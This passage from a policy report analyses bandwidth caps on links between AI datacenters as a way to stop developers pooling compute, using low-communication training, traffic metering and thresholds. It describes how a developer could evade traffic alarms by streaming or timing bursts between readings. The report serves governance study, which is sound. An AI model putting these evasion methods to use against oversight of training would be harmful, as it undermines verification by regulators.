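| 100 local steps | 16 | 1,000 seconds | 16 Gbit/s |
| 100 local steps, 4-bit updates | 4 | 1,000 seconds | 4 Gbit/s |
| Google's settings (24 local steps) | 4 | 240 seconds | 17 Gbit/s |
| Covenant-72B's settings (30 local steps) | 0.22 | 300 seconds | 0.7 Gbit/s |

At 4 Gbit/s, the two sites would use 1/400 of the bandwidth of synchronous training. One ordinary 400 Gbit/s wavelength could carry the traffic of 100 such runs. These rates assume that the sites stream their updates evenly.

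Shorter steps raise the rate. If the same sites trained a mixture-of-experts model with steps of 0.35 seconds, the rate would be about 115 Gbit/s with 100 local steps and 4-bit updates, compared with 46 Tbit/s without either measure. The developer could reduce it further by compressing updates more or taking more local steps.

Scher and Thiergart made a rough allowance for exchanging 100 times less data 100 times less often, a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic. Covenant-72B's settings reduced traffic about 2,200-fold compared with the 16-bit gradients Scher and Thiergart assumed, so their allowance exceeded this run's reduction by a factor of less than five.

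### What is unproven at frontier scale

All of these figures for a trillion parameters extrapolate from much smaller runs. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly one-thousandth of what Epoch AI's estimates imply for Grok 4. Some openly documented runs are also larger. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. That run needs about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and its model has seven times as many total parameters.

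Google has shown that Decoupled DiLoCo matches the quality of data-parallel training for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of up to 3.8 billion active parameters. Google reported the 12-billion-parameter run as evidence of speed.

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, note that quality falls as sites train alone for longer. The sites' copies drift further apart, and the average of their changes becomes a poorer guide to what one synchronized model would have learned. Under simplifying assumptions, Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, derived an upper limit on the average squared distance between the copies. This limit rises in proportion to H. A developer therefore cannot keep raising H to meet a tighter link cap without losing quality.

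DiLoCo can match or beat data-parallel training with a few groups, but it falls behind as more are added. Horoi and colleagues closed much of the gap with a better way to combine the groups' changes, which they tested with up to 128 groups and models of up to a billion parameters. Google saw slightly worse results with 16 learners than with eight, although it expected larger models and more training text to reduce the difference.

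For sites near the compute cap, the number of groups may matter less than these results suggest. Accelerators within a large site can still synchronize at every step, so each site would act as a single group, and DiLoCo works best with two to eight groups. The losses with 16 or more groups matter more if someone is hiding many small clusters, or if a very low cap would force a developer to use dozens of sites.

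Some evidence suggests that low-communication training compares better with data-parallel training at larger scale. In Google's tests of a 2-billion-parameter model, eight learners scored slightly below data-parallel training after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1 on average across text benchmarks) and slightly above it after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) also found DiLoCo highly competitive with data-parallel training, but warned that tuning its extra settings may take too much computation for very large models. A developer would have to guess some of them from smaller runs, and a wrong guess could waste a great deal of computation.

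Combining 100 local steps with 4-bit updates also needs testing at scale. INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter run over the internet, used 100 local steps with 8-bit updates, and Google tested 4-bit updates with 24 local steps. Each choice looks workable, but neither run shows how the two together would affect a trillion-parameter model.

A developer under a per-site cap could still accept some loss of quality from pooling two sites, because a run at one capped site would have half the computation. If low-communication training wasted a fifth of the computation at two sites, the pooled run would do 1.6 times as much useful computation as one site alone. Losses would have to approach half of the computation to deter the developer from pooling, and those published so far for small numbers of groups are far smaller.

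### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, is easier to split across sites. The model attempts many tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a program. A grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so accelerators at different sites can work on different attempts without exchanging data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* lists reinforcement learning, data parallelism and model parallelism as the main ways to train over the internet.

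Suppose one site trains a model and another generates samples from it. The generating site sends back text and regularly receives a new copy of the model, so that its samples reflect the latest training. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 Tbit. If the training site sends a new copy every ten minutes, the link must carry about 13 Gbit/s toward the generating site. Sending a copy every hour would need only 2.2 Gbit/s, but the samples would come from an older model.

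Much less data goes the other way. Scaling up Scher and Thiergart's estimate gives about 66 MB/s, or 0.5 Gbit/s, of text for a site with 100,000 accelerators. Some training methods also need the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. Including these could multiply the figure a few times, but it would still be well below the traffic in new weights.

This arrangement uses more bandwidth than the 4 Gbit/s of the DiLoCo example, but it keeps models from drifting apart because only one site updates the model, and it can do so synchronously on its own network. The drawback is that the samples are a few minutes out of date. A developer could also combine the approaches, with several sites training together through DiLoCo while others generate samples.

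How far this weakens a per-site cap depends on how much of a run's computation goes into generating samples. If half does, one training site can keep one generating site of the same size busy. At 90%, it can keep nine busy. Sending all nine a new model every ten minutes would take about 120 Gbit/s out of the training site, but each generating site would receive only 13 Gbit/s.

The evidence on how much computation would go to sample generation is qualitative. Epoch AI expected it to take much of the computation in its 10-gigawatt design but gave no figure. The share would also depend partly on the rules, because a cap on the size of each site would give developers a reason to shift computation from pre-training to sample generation, which needs little bandwidth and works at sites that never update the model.

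## Which quantity to regulate

Sites that train a model together may exchange anywhere from less than 1 Gbit/s to tens of Tbit/s, in a steady stream, in short bursts or as one-way copies of the model. A law could limit this exchange by capping the number of fiber pairs between the sites, the number of wavelengths on those pairs, the capacity of the equipment that lights the fiber, the capacity the owner has bought under contract, or the data actually sent. Telecom companies already record all five for engineering or billing. The five differ in how much a site can raise its actual data rate without changing the capped quantity, and in how much ordinary traffic a cap would restrict.

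### Fiber pairs and wavelengths

Fiber pairs are the easiest to count. Each pair follows a fixed route, and when one is leased, the carrier and the customer each keep a copy of the contract. Most of the fiber also goes to a few kinds of buyer. Hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other carriers made 95% of long-haul fiber purchases from the American network operator Zayo in 2025, according to its sales summary, *Organizations That Treat Networks as an AI Afterthought Will Struggle*. In July 2026 Verizon and Google signed a dark fiber deal worth over $1 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*.

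The number of fiber pairs is a poor guide to the data rate. A fully lit pair can carry 25.6 Tbit/s, 16 times the minimum for synchronous training in the example of a trillion-parameter model split across two sites, so even a limit of one pair would permit that run. A limit of zero would keep site owners from leasing or laying fiber between AI sites, but they could still buy wavelengths from a carrier. It would also forbid the backup route that a careful operator keeps in case the first is cut.

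Counting active wavelengths comes closer to measuring the data rate, because carriers sell wavelengths at a stated speed. For example, a 100 Gbit/s wavelength between Miami and São Paulo cost about $12,000 a month at the end of 2024, according to TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026). A regulator can count leased wavelengths from the carrier's invoices. When a company lights its own fiber, only that company has a complete record, in the software that manages its optical equipment.

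Operators can change a wavelength's speed by replacing its transponders, however. Nokia's *1830 Express Transport Cross-Connect (XTC)* describes a system that runs at 200 Gbit/s per wavelength. The American carrier Lumen can replace its 400 Gbit/s modules with 800 Gbit/s or 1.6 Tbit/s ones as demand grows, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen deploys 400G on a routed optical network*. Four wavelengths could therefore carry 0.8 Tbit/s or 6.4 Tbit/s, and the gap will widen as transponders improve. A regulator could fix this by limiting both the number of wavelengths and the speed of each, which amounts to limiting lit capacity.

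### Lit capacity and contracted capacity

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, already defines lit capacity for the reports it requires from companies on submarine cables between the United States and other countries. Under the FCC's *Filing Manual for Section 43.82 Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026), lit capacity includes what a company uses to serve customers, what it reserves for itself or for restoring service after a failure, and any unused capacity available for immediate use. A link cap needs to count this unused capacity because a developer could use it for a training run at once.

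The phrase "available for immediate use" would need tightening. Nokia says operators of its system can activate installed capacity within minutes, without sending a technician. A site could report 400 Gbit/s while its equipment room held several Tbit/s that an engineer could switch on remotely. A link cap would be harder to evade if it counted everything the installed equipment can carry, including capacity the operator has not activated. The FCC is moving in that direction. According to its *Office of International Affairs Reminds Cable Landing Licensees and Common Carriers* (2026), it has adopted rules that will add available, planned and design capacity to the reports and require companies to say whether they own or control the terminal equipment at each end of a cable. Neither rule was in effect when the FCC published the notice in February 2026.

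FCC reports are also too infrequent for a link cap. Companies report their December 31 capacity by the end of March each year, so a 90-day training run could start and finish between two counts. The FCC's enforcement rules would still be useful. A company officer must certify each report, inaccurate reports can lead to prosecution, and companies must keep supporting records for three years. A link cap could apply the same rules to a dated log of every change in capacity.

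A carrier's fiber usually serves many customers, so a regulator also has to decide how much of the capacity to attribute to each company. The FCC has each company add up what it owns and what it leases from others, then subtract what it leases out. Affiliated companies generally file separate reports. If a link cap also treated affiliates separately, a developer could avoid it by dividing its capacity among subsidiaries, so the regulator would have to count their capacity together.

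Limiting lit capacity would restrict a good deal of lawful use, because operators keep much more capacity than they normally need. Mauldin estimated in *Global Internet Traffic and Capacity Return to Regularly Scheduled Programming* that traffic filled 26% of international internet capacity on average in 2021, and 45% at peak times. At 26%, a company sending 100 Gbit/s would have about 385 Gbit/s of lit capacity. Operators may use a larger share of the capacity on private links between AI sites, since they control both ends and can schedule the traffic.

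Contracted capacity is the data rate that a customer's contracts entitle it to. Google Cloud, for instance, sells private connections to its network in circuits of 400 Gbit/s, with up to 3.2 Tbit/s in a single connection. The seller and the buyer both hold the contract, so a regulator can compare their copies. Capacity that customers reserve for emergencies would count against their cap even if they sent nothing over it.

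Capping contracted capacity works poorly for the companies most likely to pool large sites. *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that content, cloud and AI companies accounted for 75% of international capacity in use in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks between their datacenters. Meta also designs and runs its own network (Meta, *10X Backbone*, 2025). A company that owns its fiber has no capacity contract for a regulator to read, and a dark fiber lease covers only the strands, leaving the speed to the customer. Newer GPU cloud companies may lack private networks, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. The cap would therefore restrict them while largely missing their biggest competitors.

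### Measured traffic

The last candidate is the amount of data that crosses a link in a given period. Network equipment already counts this, and carriers sample the counts to calculate bills. Jantzen's *How is usage billing calculated for Equinix Connect?* explains that Equinix, which runs datacenters and connections between them, takes a sample every five minutes. That gives 8,640 samples in a 30-day month. Equinix ignores the highest 432, or 36 hours' worth, so that brief spikes don't raise the bill. Cloudflare's *Bandwidth measurement* calls this method an industry standard.

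Low-communication training could add nothing to such a bill. Suppose two sites exchange their updates once every 100 minutes, which is 600 local steps of 10 seconds, and fit each exchange into a single five-minute sample. Training traffic then appears in one sample in 20, which is the share that the billing rule discards. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, each site would send about 53 Gbit/s for five minutes at a time without affecting the bill, so a regulator would need the raw traffic counts.

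The advantage of limiting traffic is that idle capacity doesn't count, so a company can keep spare routes and reserve equipment. But a regulator can't tell from a byte count why a company sent the data, and Mauldin notes that demand from AI cannot be separated from other demand. Some AI services also send a lot of data between sites without doing any training. To answer a request, a model first reads the whole prompt, which produces a large cache of intermediate results, then uses the cache to write its answer. A company can do the reading at one site and the writing at another if it sends the cache between them.

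*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, estimates how much bandwidth this takes, using a model of the whole system and processing speeds measured on real hardware. A group of 32 GPUs reading long prompts for a trillion-parameter model would send an average of 13 Gbit/s to the writing site, more than three times the 4 Gbit/s that low-communication training might need for a model of that size. The paper estimates about 1.8 Tbit/s for a 10,000-GPU site, slightly above the 1.6 Tbit/s minimum for synchronous training in the two-site example. These figures assume recent model designs that shrink the cache. With one older design, 512 GPUs would need 3.8 Tbit/s, which the paper considers too much to send between datacenters.

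| Quantity | What it counts | Who keeps the record | What a site can change while the number stays the same | Lawful use it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber pairs | Pairs owned or leased on a route | Carrier and site owner, in sale and lease contracts | Data rate, from zero to tens of Tbit/s per pair | Backup routes and fiber bought for future growth |
| Active wavelengths | Separate light streams on a route | Carrier for leased wavelengths, site owner for its own | Speed of each wavelength, by a factor of eight in the examples above | Backup wavelengths and traffic on slow, older equipment |
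| Lit capacity | Data rate that active equipment can carry | Whoever runs the equipment at the ends | Equipment installed but switched off, unless the rule counts it | Spare capacity for peaks and failures |
| Contracted capacity | Data rate stated in contracts | Buyer and seller | Everything on owned fiber or leased dark fiber | Reserved capacity, mainly at smaller companies |
| Measured traffic | Data that crosses in a set period | Network owner's counters, carrier's billing samples | Purpose of the traffic, and its timing within the period | Backups, stored data and split inference |

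Lit capacity is the best of the five for limiting synchronous training, provided that it includes installed equipment the operator hasn't activated. A link cannot carry more than its equipment allows, whatever the software at either end reports. But lit capacity is too coarse a measure for restricting low-communication training, which needs only a small part of one wavelength. To restrict those runs, a regulator would have to limit the traffic itself with a device that meters or slows it.

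### Peak rate, average rate and volume

A traffic limit also needs a time window, which determines which traffic the limit affects. A peak limit applies at every moment, an average limit over a minute or an hour, and a volume limit over a day or longer. A limit of 20 terabytes (TB) per day is the same as an average limit of about 1.9 Gbit/s over 24 hours.

Take the two sites that exchange 4 Tbit every 1,000 seconds under low-communication training. They can send it in 50-second bursts or stream it evenly. A hospital company with a link of its own might send the same amount each day as a one-hour backup at night. Synchronous training of the same model, with each exchange squeezed into one second of a 10-second step, sends 400 times as much:

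| Traffic in each direction | Peak rate | Average over the busiest hour | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 16 Tbit/s | 1.6 Tbit/s | 17,280 TB |
| Low-communication training, in bursts | 80 Gbit/s | 4.4 Gbit/s | 43 TB |
| Low-communication training, streamed | 4 Gbit/s | 4 Gbit/s | 43 TB |
| Nightly backup | 96 Gbit/s | 96 Gbit/s | 43 TB |

With a peak limit of 50 Gbit/s, each synchronous exchange would take more than five minutes, so the synchronous run would be impractically slow. The limit would lengthen the low-communication bursts from 50 seconds to 80 and would not affect the streamed version. Limiting the hourly average to 10 Gbit/s would affect neither low-communication version, but the hospital company's backup would take almost 10 hours. Only a daily volume limit, such as 20 TB, would restrict low-communication training however the developer scheduled it.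 The developer would have to compress the updates further or exchange them less than half as often, and the hospital company would have to leave more than half of its backup unsent.

The direction of traffic can partly distinguish distributed training from other traffic. Backups, split inference and new copies of a model flow mostly one way, while sites that average their updates must each send and receive similar amounts. A regulator could therefore limit the smaller of a site's incoming and outgoing totals. Cloudflare's billing method uses the larger of the two, which discards this information. The limit would have to count everything entering and leaving a site, because three sites in a ring can average their updates while each link carries data in only one direction. It would still miss reinforcement learning in which one site trains the model and the others only generate samples.

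### The 2026 limiter experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a rate limit and a volume limit in July 2026, in a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher. They used two machines with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100 Gbit/s link, and installed software on both machines to record how much data they exchanged. They then ran ordinary training, inference and a low-communication run meant to escape detection.

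Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a small mixture-of-experts model produced average traffic of about 1 to 3 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second (kB/s), at least 100,000 times less. Image generation produced the most traffic of any inference tested, with peaks of about 700 kB/s. Video generation produced less because each clip took so long to compute. Loading a model onto the machines caused a brief spike above 1 MB/s, which Scher and Thiergart's physical switch was meant to solve.

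In the low-communication run, the machines synchronized only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the run was still easy to spot because the link was idle for long periods between bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second (MB/s). Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alarm at 1 MB/s and another at 2 GB per hour. Their software took readings only every 15 seconds, so a developer could hide a short burst between two readings. The hourly alarm was meant to catch the data that accumulated from such bursts.

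The bursts came from the basic version of DiLoCo, and a streamed version would be harder to catch. At a steady 1 MB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take about 116 days to cross the link, but the low-communication run's 100 GB would take 28 hours. Keeping below 2 GB per hour would stretch that to 50 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this, and they say it is unknown whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic than theirs. For a small model, though, a patient developer could probably avoid setting off either alarm.

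They also call their system trivially easy to fool. The party being checked controlled the machines that ran the reporting software and could alter the readings. The software monitored only the main network port and the connections inside each machine. The test also used only four GPUs and small models, whereas a single model in a commercial datacenter may run across dozens of GPUs.

Some of this would carry over to links between datacenters. The alarms used only the quantity and timing of the traffic, so a company could encrypt everything and still show that it complied. Combining a rate alarm with a volume alarm would be useful at any scale. A developer can avoid the first by streaming its data and the second by sending less, but it would have to do both to avoid triggering either alarm.

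The 100,000-fold gap in traffic between training and inference would not carry over to links between datacenters. In the text-inference test, the whole model fitted on one machine, but a site that splits inference with another can send more than 1 Tbit/s. The training figures were also unusually high for the size of the models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin divided each model among all four GPUs, so at every step the machines had to fetch each other's parameters as well as exchange gradients. Datacenters that each hold a full copy exchange only gradients, so their training traffic could overlap with lawful traffic.

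Regulating the rate per GPU has a similar problem. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a limit of 1 Gbit/s in each direction for a pod of 72 GPUs, averaged over 60 seconds, which is about 14 Mbit/s per GPU. At that rate, a site with 100,000 GPUs would be allowed about 1.4 Tbit/s, nearly enough for synchronous training in the two-site example and far more than low-communication training needs. The design, which Lucid Computing has not yet built, relies partly on each pod being too small to hold a full copy of a new frontier model during training, but a large site can hold one.

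Taking the meter out of the checked party's control would answer the most serious objection to the experiment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* builds on earlier proposals to do this with separate network equipment. That equipment would have to handle far more traffic on long-haul links than on the experiment's 100 Gbit/s link. According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), links between datacenter regions in its Prometheus cluster can carry 16 to 48 Pbit/s, at least 160,000 times as much. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists, among other open questions, whether manufacturers can produce enough secure equipment for high data rates. Average traffic may also be easier to measure than peaks, because traditional networks often fail to detect the very short bursts that AI workloads produce, according to Google Cloud.

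## Where to set the threshold

A law that caps links has to set a number, whatever quantity it limits. One treaty draft and two US government texts already use data rates between AI machines, of 25, 100 and 300 Gbit/s, to decide which hardware counts as a single cluster that its owner must register or report. None of these texts limits how fast the hardware may communicate, and none of the numbers appears to come from a calculation of what training needs.

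### Three lines that define a cluster

The lowest threshold, 25 Gbit/s, is in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues and applies to the total bandwidth between separate machines. If chips joined above that rate add up to more than 16 H100-equivalents, governments would have 120 days to bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, serial numbers and connections, which they would update every 90 days. MIRI chose the figure to keep ordinary people from breaking the rules by accident. It is lower than the bandwidth between AI machines but higher than that of almost any internet connection outside a datacenter.

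Under the draft, two sites that trained one model together would count as one cluster even over a slower link, but inspectors might struggle to prove the joint training. When MIRI found that small groups of chips could exploit this gap, it added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes for unregistered clusters and left the bandwidth threshold unchanged. The memory limit does not affect large sites, which are far above it.

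The American thresholds began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (*EO 14110*, 2024). The order required companies to report any cluster in a single datacenter whose machines were connected at over 100 Gbit/s and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100-equivalents, so a site at the illustrative cap of 100,000 would have fallen just below the threshold. Linking two such sites would not have triggered reporting either, because the order counted only machines in the same datacenter.

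In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that would have raised the threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the single-datacenter condition (Federal Register, 2024). Two linked sites at the cap could then have counted as one cluster. This is uncertain because the proposed regulation refers to "data center networking", which may not include a fiber route between cities, although the explanation published with it refers only to "networking". The order behind the proposal was revoked in January 2025, and a later order required officials to review everything done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

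A reporting threshold can be imprecise without doing much harm, because a company that poses no risk but exceeds it just files some unnecessary paperwork. The Commerce Department estimated that at most 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and clusters, and that the new reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. A bandwidth cap has to be more precise, because it stops lawful business if it is too low and fails to prevent datacenters from pooling their computing power if it is too high. It therefore has to be based on the traffic that training produces.

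### One data rate for every link

An absolute threshold allows every link the same data rate, whatever sites it joins. In the example of two capped sites training a trillion-parameter model, each site sends 16 Tbit per synchronous step and computes for 10 seconds. One site alone would need 20 seconds to process the same batch. If the exchange overlaps with computation, a step lasts as long as the slower of the two, which gives these results:

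| Threshold | Time for one synchronous exchange | Synchronous run at two sites, compared with one site alone | Share of the threshold that low-communication training uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 640 seconds | 32 times slower | 16% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 8 times slower | 4% |
| 300 Gbit/s | 53 seconds | 2.7 times slower | 1.3% |
| 800 Gbit/s | 20 seconds | Same speed | 0.5% |
| 1.6 Tbit/s | 10 seconds | Twice as fast | 0.25% |

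Any threshold between 4 Gbit/s and 1.6 Tbit/s slows the synchronous run but not the low-communication one. Below 800 Gbit/s, a developer would do better to train at one site than to pool two synchronously. The three existing thresholds are all below 800 Gbit/s, so each would work as a cap on synchronous training across two sites, but none would affect a developer who uses low-communication methods.

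The developer could respond with larger batches, which need fewer exchanges. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post based on about a week's research, roughly estimates that this could reduce exchanges less than tenfold before training suffers substantially. With batches ten times as large, a step would take 100 seconds at two sites and 200 seconds at one, so pooling would stop saving time at 80 Gbit/s. A cautious regulator who wanted to rule out synchronous pooling at this scale could therefore set the threshold at about 80 Gbit/s.

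Some lawful traffic would fit under that limit. The hospital company's nightly backup would take 72 minutes instead of an hour. Split inference would be affected much more, because a 10,000-GPU site that processes prompts could need about 22 times the limit.

Instead of exchanging gradients synchronously, a developer could split the model's layers between the two sites. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token between layers as 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, according to Scher and Thiergart. If the trillion-parameter model did the same, the two sites would exchange about 4.3 Tbit/s in each direction, more than the gradients need. The hundredfold compression that Agora's contributors used would reduce this to about 43 Gbit/s, which is under the 80 Gbit/s threshold. Agora's model was more than 100 times smaller, so this compression has not been shown to work at the larger scale, but the possibility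 is a reason to doubt that the threshold is low enough.

The earlier mixture-of-experts example with 0.35-second steps needs about 115 Gbit/s even with 100 local steps and 4-bit updates, but only about 6 Gbit/s with Covenant-72B's compression. The cap would force the developer to compress more, at some risk to quality, but it would not stop the run.

A regulator would need a much lower number to restrict low-communication training as well. Scher and Thiergart set their pod limit about 100 times below the bandwidth needed for the low-communication run they considered plausible. They based their estimate of how rarely pods could exchange updates on experiments with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. For compression, they relied on a method tested in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which may tolerate compression better than training from scratch.

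The same method, applied to the two-site example, gives a minimum of 160 Mbit/s for training and a cap of 1.6 Mbit/s. For comparison, Rahman cites an average download speed of 310 Mbit/s for American households. A cap this strict is close to a ban on linking the sites. Copying the trillion-parameter model from one site to the other at 1.6 Mbit/s would take about 116 days, so owners would need an occasional fast connection, like the physical switch proposed for pods.

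Scher and Thiergart also compare their limit with a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt to slow model theft by restricting how much data can leave a datacenter. They suggest that a ten-hour transfer might dissuade a developer from distributed training, though not stop a thief. Sending a trillion 16-bit parameters in ten hours requires 444 Mbit/s. But at that rate, an update to a model of that size, compressed as much as Covenant-72B's, would take about eight minutes to send. A threshold based on transfer time must therefore assume a compressed update, and the regulator has to guess how much compression developers will achieve.

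Theory is little help with that guess. As the forum post notes, a gradient contains no more information than the text used to compute it, given the model. In the two-site example, each site's share of a batch is about 82 million tokens, or 1.4 Gbit at 17 bits per token, so sending the text instead of the gradient would need only 140 Mbit/s. This would be useless in practice, because the receiving site would have to repeat the other site's computation to recover the gradient. But it means a regulator cannot pick a data rate between 140 Mbit/s and 1.6 Tbit/s and prove that no synchronous method could work below it.

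### A data rate that rises with computing power

A proportional threshold scales the permitted data rate with the computing power at the two ends of a link. This seems fairer to large sites, which have more ordinary traffic to send. How well it restrains training depends on how fast the bandwidth needed for synchronous training grows with the hardware.

Suppose the computing power in a pooled run grows by a factor of x and the run still lasts 90 days. The total computation, which is proportional to parameters times tokens if the model uses all its parameters on every token, then also grows by x. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule from a 2022 study of how to spend a fixed training budget, developers get the best results by growing the model and the text together. If the text grows and the critical batch size follows its square root, as Epoch AI estimates, then:

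parameters and tokens each grow by x^(1/2)

batch size grows by the square root of the tokens, or x^(1/4)

number of steps = tokens ÷ batch size, which grows by x^(1/4)

time per step = 90 days ÷ number of steps, which shrinks by x^(1/4)

required data rate = gradient ÷ time per step, which grows by x^(1/2) × x^(1/4) = x^(3/4)

Training with ten times the computing power needs about 5.6 times the bandwidth. A threshold proportional to computing power allows ten times as much bandwidth, so each tenfold increase in computing power makes the cap about 1.8 times looser relative to what training needs. The same increase makes an absolute threshold about 5.6 times tighter.

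The table applies this to two equal sites. The absolute threshold is 80 Gbit/s. The proportional threshold is 0.4 Mbit/s per H100-equivalent, counting both sites, which also comes to 80 Gbit/s when both are at the illustrative cap. The percentages are the share of the synchronous requirement that each threshold allows.

| H100-equivalents at each site | Model size | Synchronous training needs | Absolute threshold allows | Proportional threshold allows |
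|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 trillion | 285 Gbit/s | 80 Gbit/s (28%) | 8 Gbit/s (2.8%) |
| 100,000 | 1 trillion | 1.6 Tbit/s | 80 Gbit/s (5%) | 80 Gbit/s (5%) |
| 1 million | 3.2 trillion | 9 Tbit/s | 80 Gbit/s (0.9%) | 800 Gbit/s (8.9%) |
| 10 million | 10 trillion | 51 Tbit/s | 80 Gbit/s (0.2%) | 8 Tbit/s (16%) |

With ordinary batches, two sites gain from synchronous pooling only if the link carries at least half of the requirement. The proportional threshold stays far below that even in the last row. However, it loosens as computing power grows, which matters if the developer can also use batches ten times as large. Pooling then helps once the link carries more than 5% of the ordinary-batch requirement. A proportional cap that just prevented pooling at 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore fail at one million, where two sites together could train about 1.8 times as fast as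 one. A threshold that rose with the three-quarter power of computing power would avoid this, but the formula would be harder to explain and defend.

A fixed per-site compute cap would stop sites from growing, so the loosening would matter only when regulators raised that cap. Until then, the two thresholds would differ mainly when a developer splits its hardware among many small sites. The size of the model, and so of the gradient, depends on the computing power of the whole pool, but the proportional allowance depends on the two sites that a link joins.

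If 200 sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each, the same total as in the two-site example, pass 4-bit updates one way around a ring after every 100 local steps, each link has to carry about 8 Gbit/s. Even Covenant-72B's settings would need about 1.5 Gbit/s. The proportional threshold would allow only 0.8 Gbit/s, while an absolute threshold of 80 Gbit/s would allow both setups. Splitting the hardware among so many sites also reduces training quality, so proportional thresholds are most effective at restricting low-communication training in the setups where it already works worst.

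The pod limits are also proportional thresholds, and they are just as loose when applied to a whole site. Scher and Thiergart's limit and the forum post's suggestion of 100 kB/s for a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents both come to about 8 kbit/s per chip. For 100,000 accelerators, that is about 0.8 Gbit/s, slightly more than a trillion-parameter run with Covenant-72B's settings would need.

### What could change the three-quarter power

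Each step of the derivation depends on choices that developers can change. If they used all their extra computation to train on more text and kept the model the same size, the required bandwidth would grow only with the square root of computing power, so ten times the hardware would need 3.2 times the bandwidth. A proportional cap would then loosen faster. Rahman notes that developers already train models on more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterward.

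A shortage of text would have the opposite effect. Rahman estimates that runs at the upper end of his scenarios, 10²⁶ operations and above, would need tens of trillions of unique tokens, more than developers have so far been able to assemble from the open web. If the supply of text stopped growing and developers used all the extra computation to train larger models, required bandwidth would grow in proportion to computing power, so a proportional cap would be equally tight at every scale. The same would happen if the supply of text kept growing but the best batch size did not.

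The length of the run has a smaller effect. If a developer trained for longer on the same hardware, and enlarged the model and the training text to match, the required bandwidth would fall with the fourth root of the time. Stretching a 90-day run to 740 days would reduce it by about 40%. Rahman uses 740 days as the practical limit under a treaty that slowed the improvement of chips and algorithms, compared with about four and a half months at today's pace. Slower progress makes long runs more attractive because a later run on better hardware is less likely to overtake them.

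Mixture-of-experts designs matter more than any of these. In the earlier example, one raised the synchronous requirement from 1.6 to 46 Tbit/s on the same hardware and batch. A model that used all its parameters would need sites about 90 times larger to reach 46 Tbit/s under the three-quarter rule. A threshold based on computing power alone would therefore be much stricter for some model designs than for others, and a regulator could not correct for this without knowing the design.

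A proportional threshold also rises with hardware that adds nothing to gradient traffic. Accelerators that generate samples for reinforcement learning raise a site's allowance as much as accelerators that compute gradients. Sites that mostly generate samples mainly need to receive new copies of the model, so the extra allowance would make it even easier to spread sample generation across several sites.

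For low-communication training, the requirement also grows with the three-quarter power of site size if the developer keeps the same number of local steps and the same compression. The 4 Gbit/s run would then need sites about 50 times larger to exceed an absolute threshold of 80 Gbit/s, and it might stay below the threshold even at that size. Rahman's simulator, which he fitted to published experiments, assumes that larger models lose less quality from long gaps between exchanges, so a developer could increase the number of local steps as the model grew.

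### The dispute over bandwidth caps

Rahman compared bandwidth caps with five other ways to stop developers from hiding a distributed training run, including chip registries, whistleblower programs and short-notice inspections. He rated the caps highly effective against private actors if a government could put them in place, weakly effective against states, and extremely burdensome for everyone else. He recommended four of the six measures, but not bandwidth caps or internet traffic monitoring.

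He rated effectiveness high because, in simulations, an evader's costs rose steeply once bandwidth fell far below household speeds. At 100 Mbit/s, distributed training cost about three times as much as training in one place, which he did not consider a substantial barrier. To create a stronger barrier, a government would have to cut consumer internet speeds drastically, which is why the burden is extreme.

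A cap on links between large declared sites would not affect home connections. The burden would fall on companies that already link their campuses and on cloud customers who keep data at several of them. That burden could be large, especially for split inference, but calling it "extreme" would be hard to justify for a limit of 80 Gbit/s.

Rahman's other objection, that low-communication training keeps working at lower data rates, is stronger for large sites. In his model, an evader loses about 2–10% of the useful computation to long gaps between exchanges and about 1% to compression. In most scenarios, most of the loss comes from averaging the work of many small groups, which can waste up to 85% of the computation. Small groups also lack the memory to hold the best model for their computing budget.

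Two or three large sites largely avoid both problems, so a cap that ruled out only synchronous training might not hinder them much. Rahman fitted his model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups, so his figures for much larger AI models are extrapolations. Covenant-72B later did better than several of his assumptions, though.

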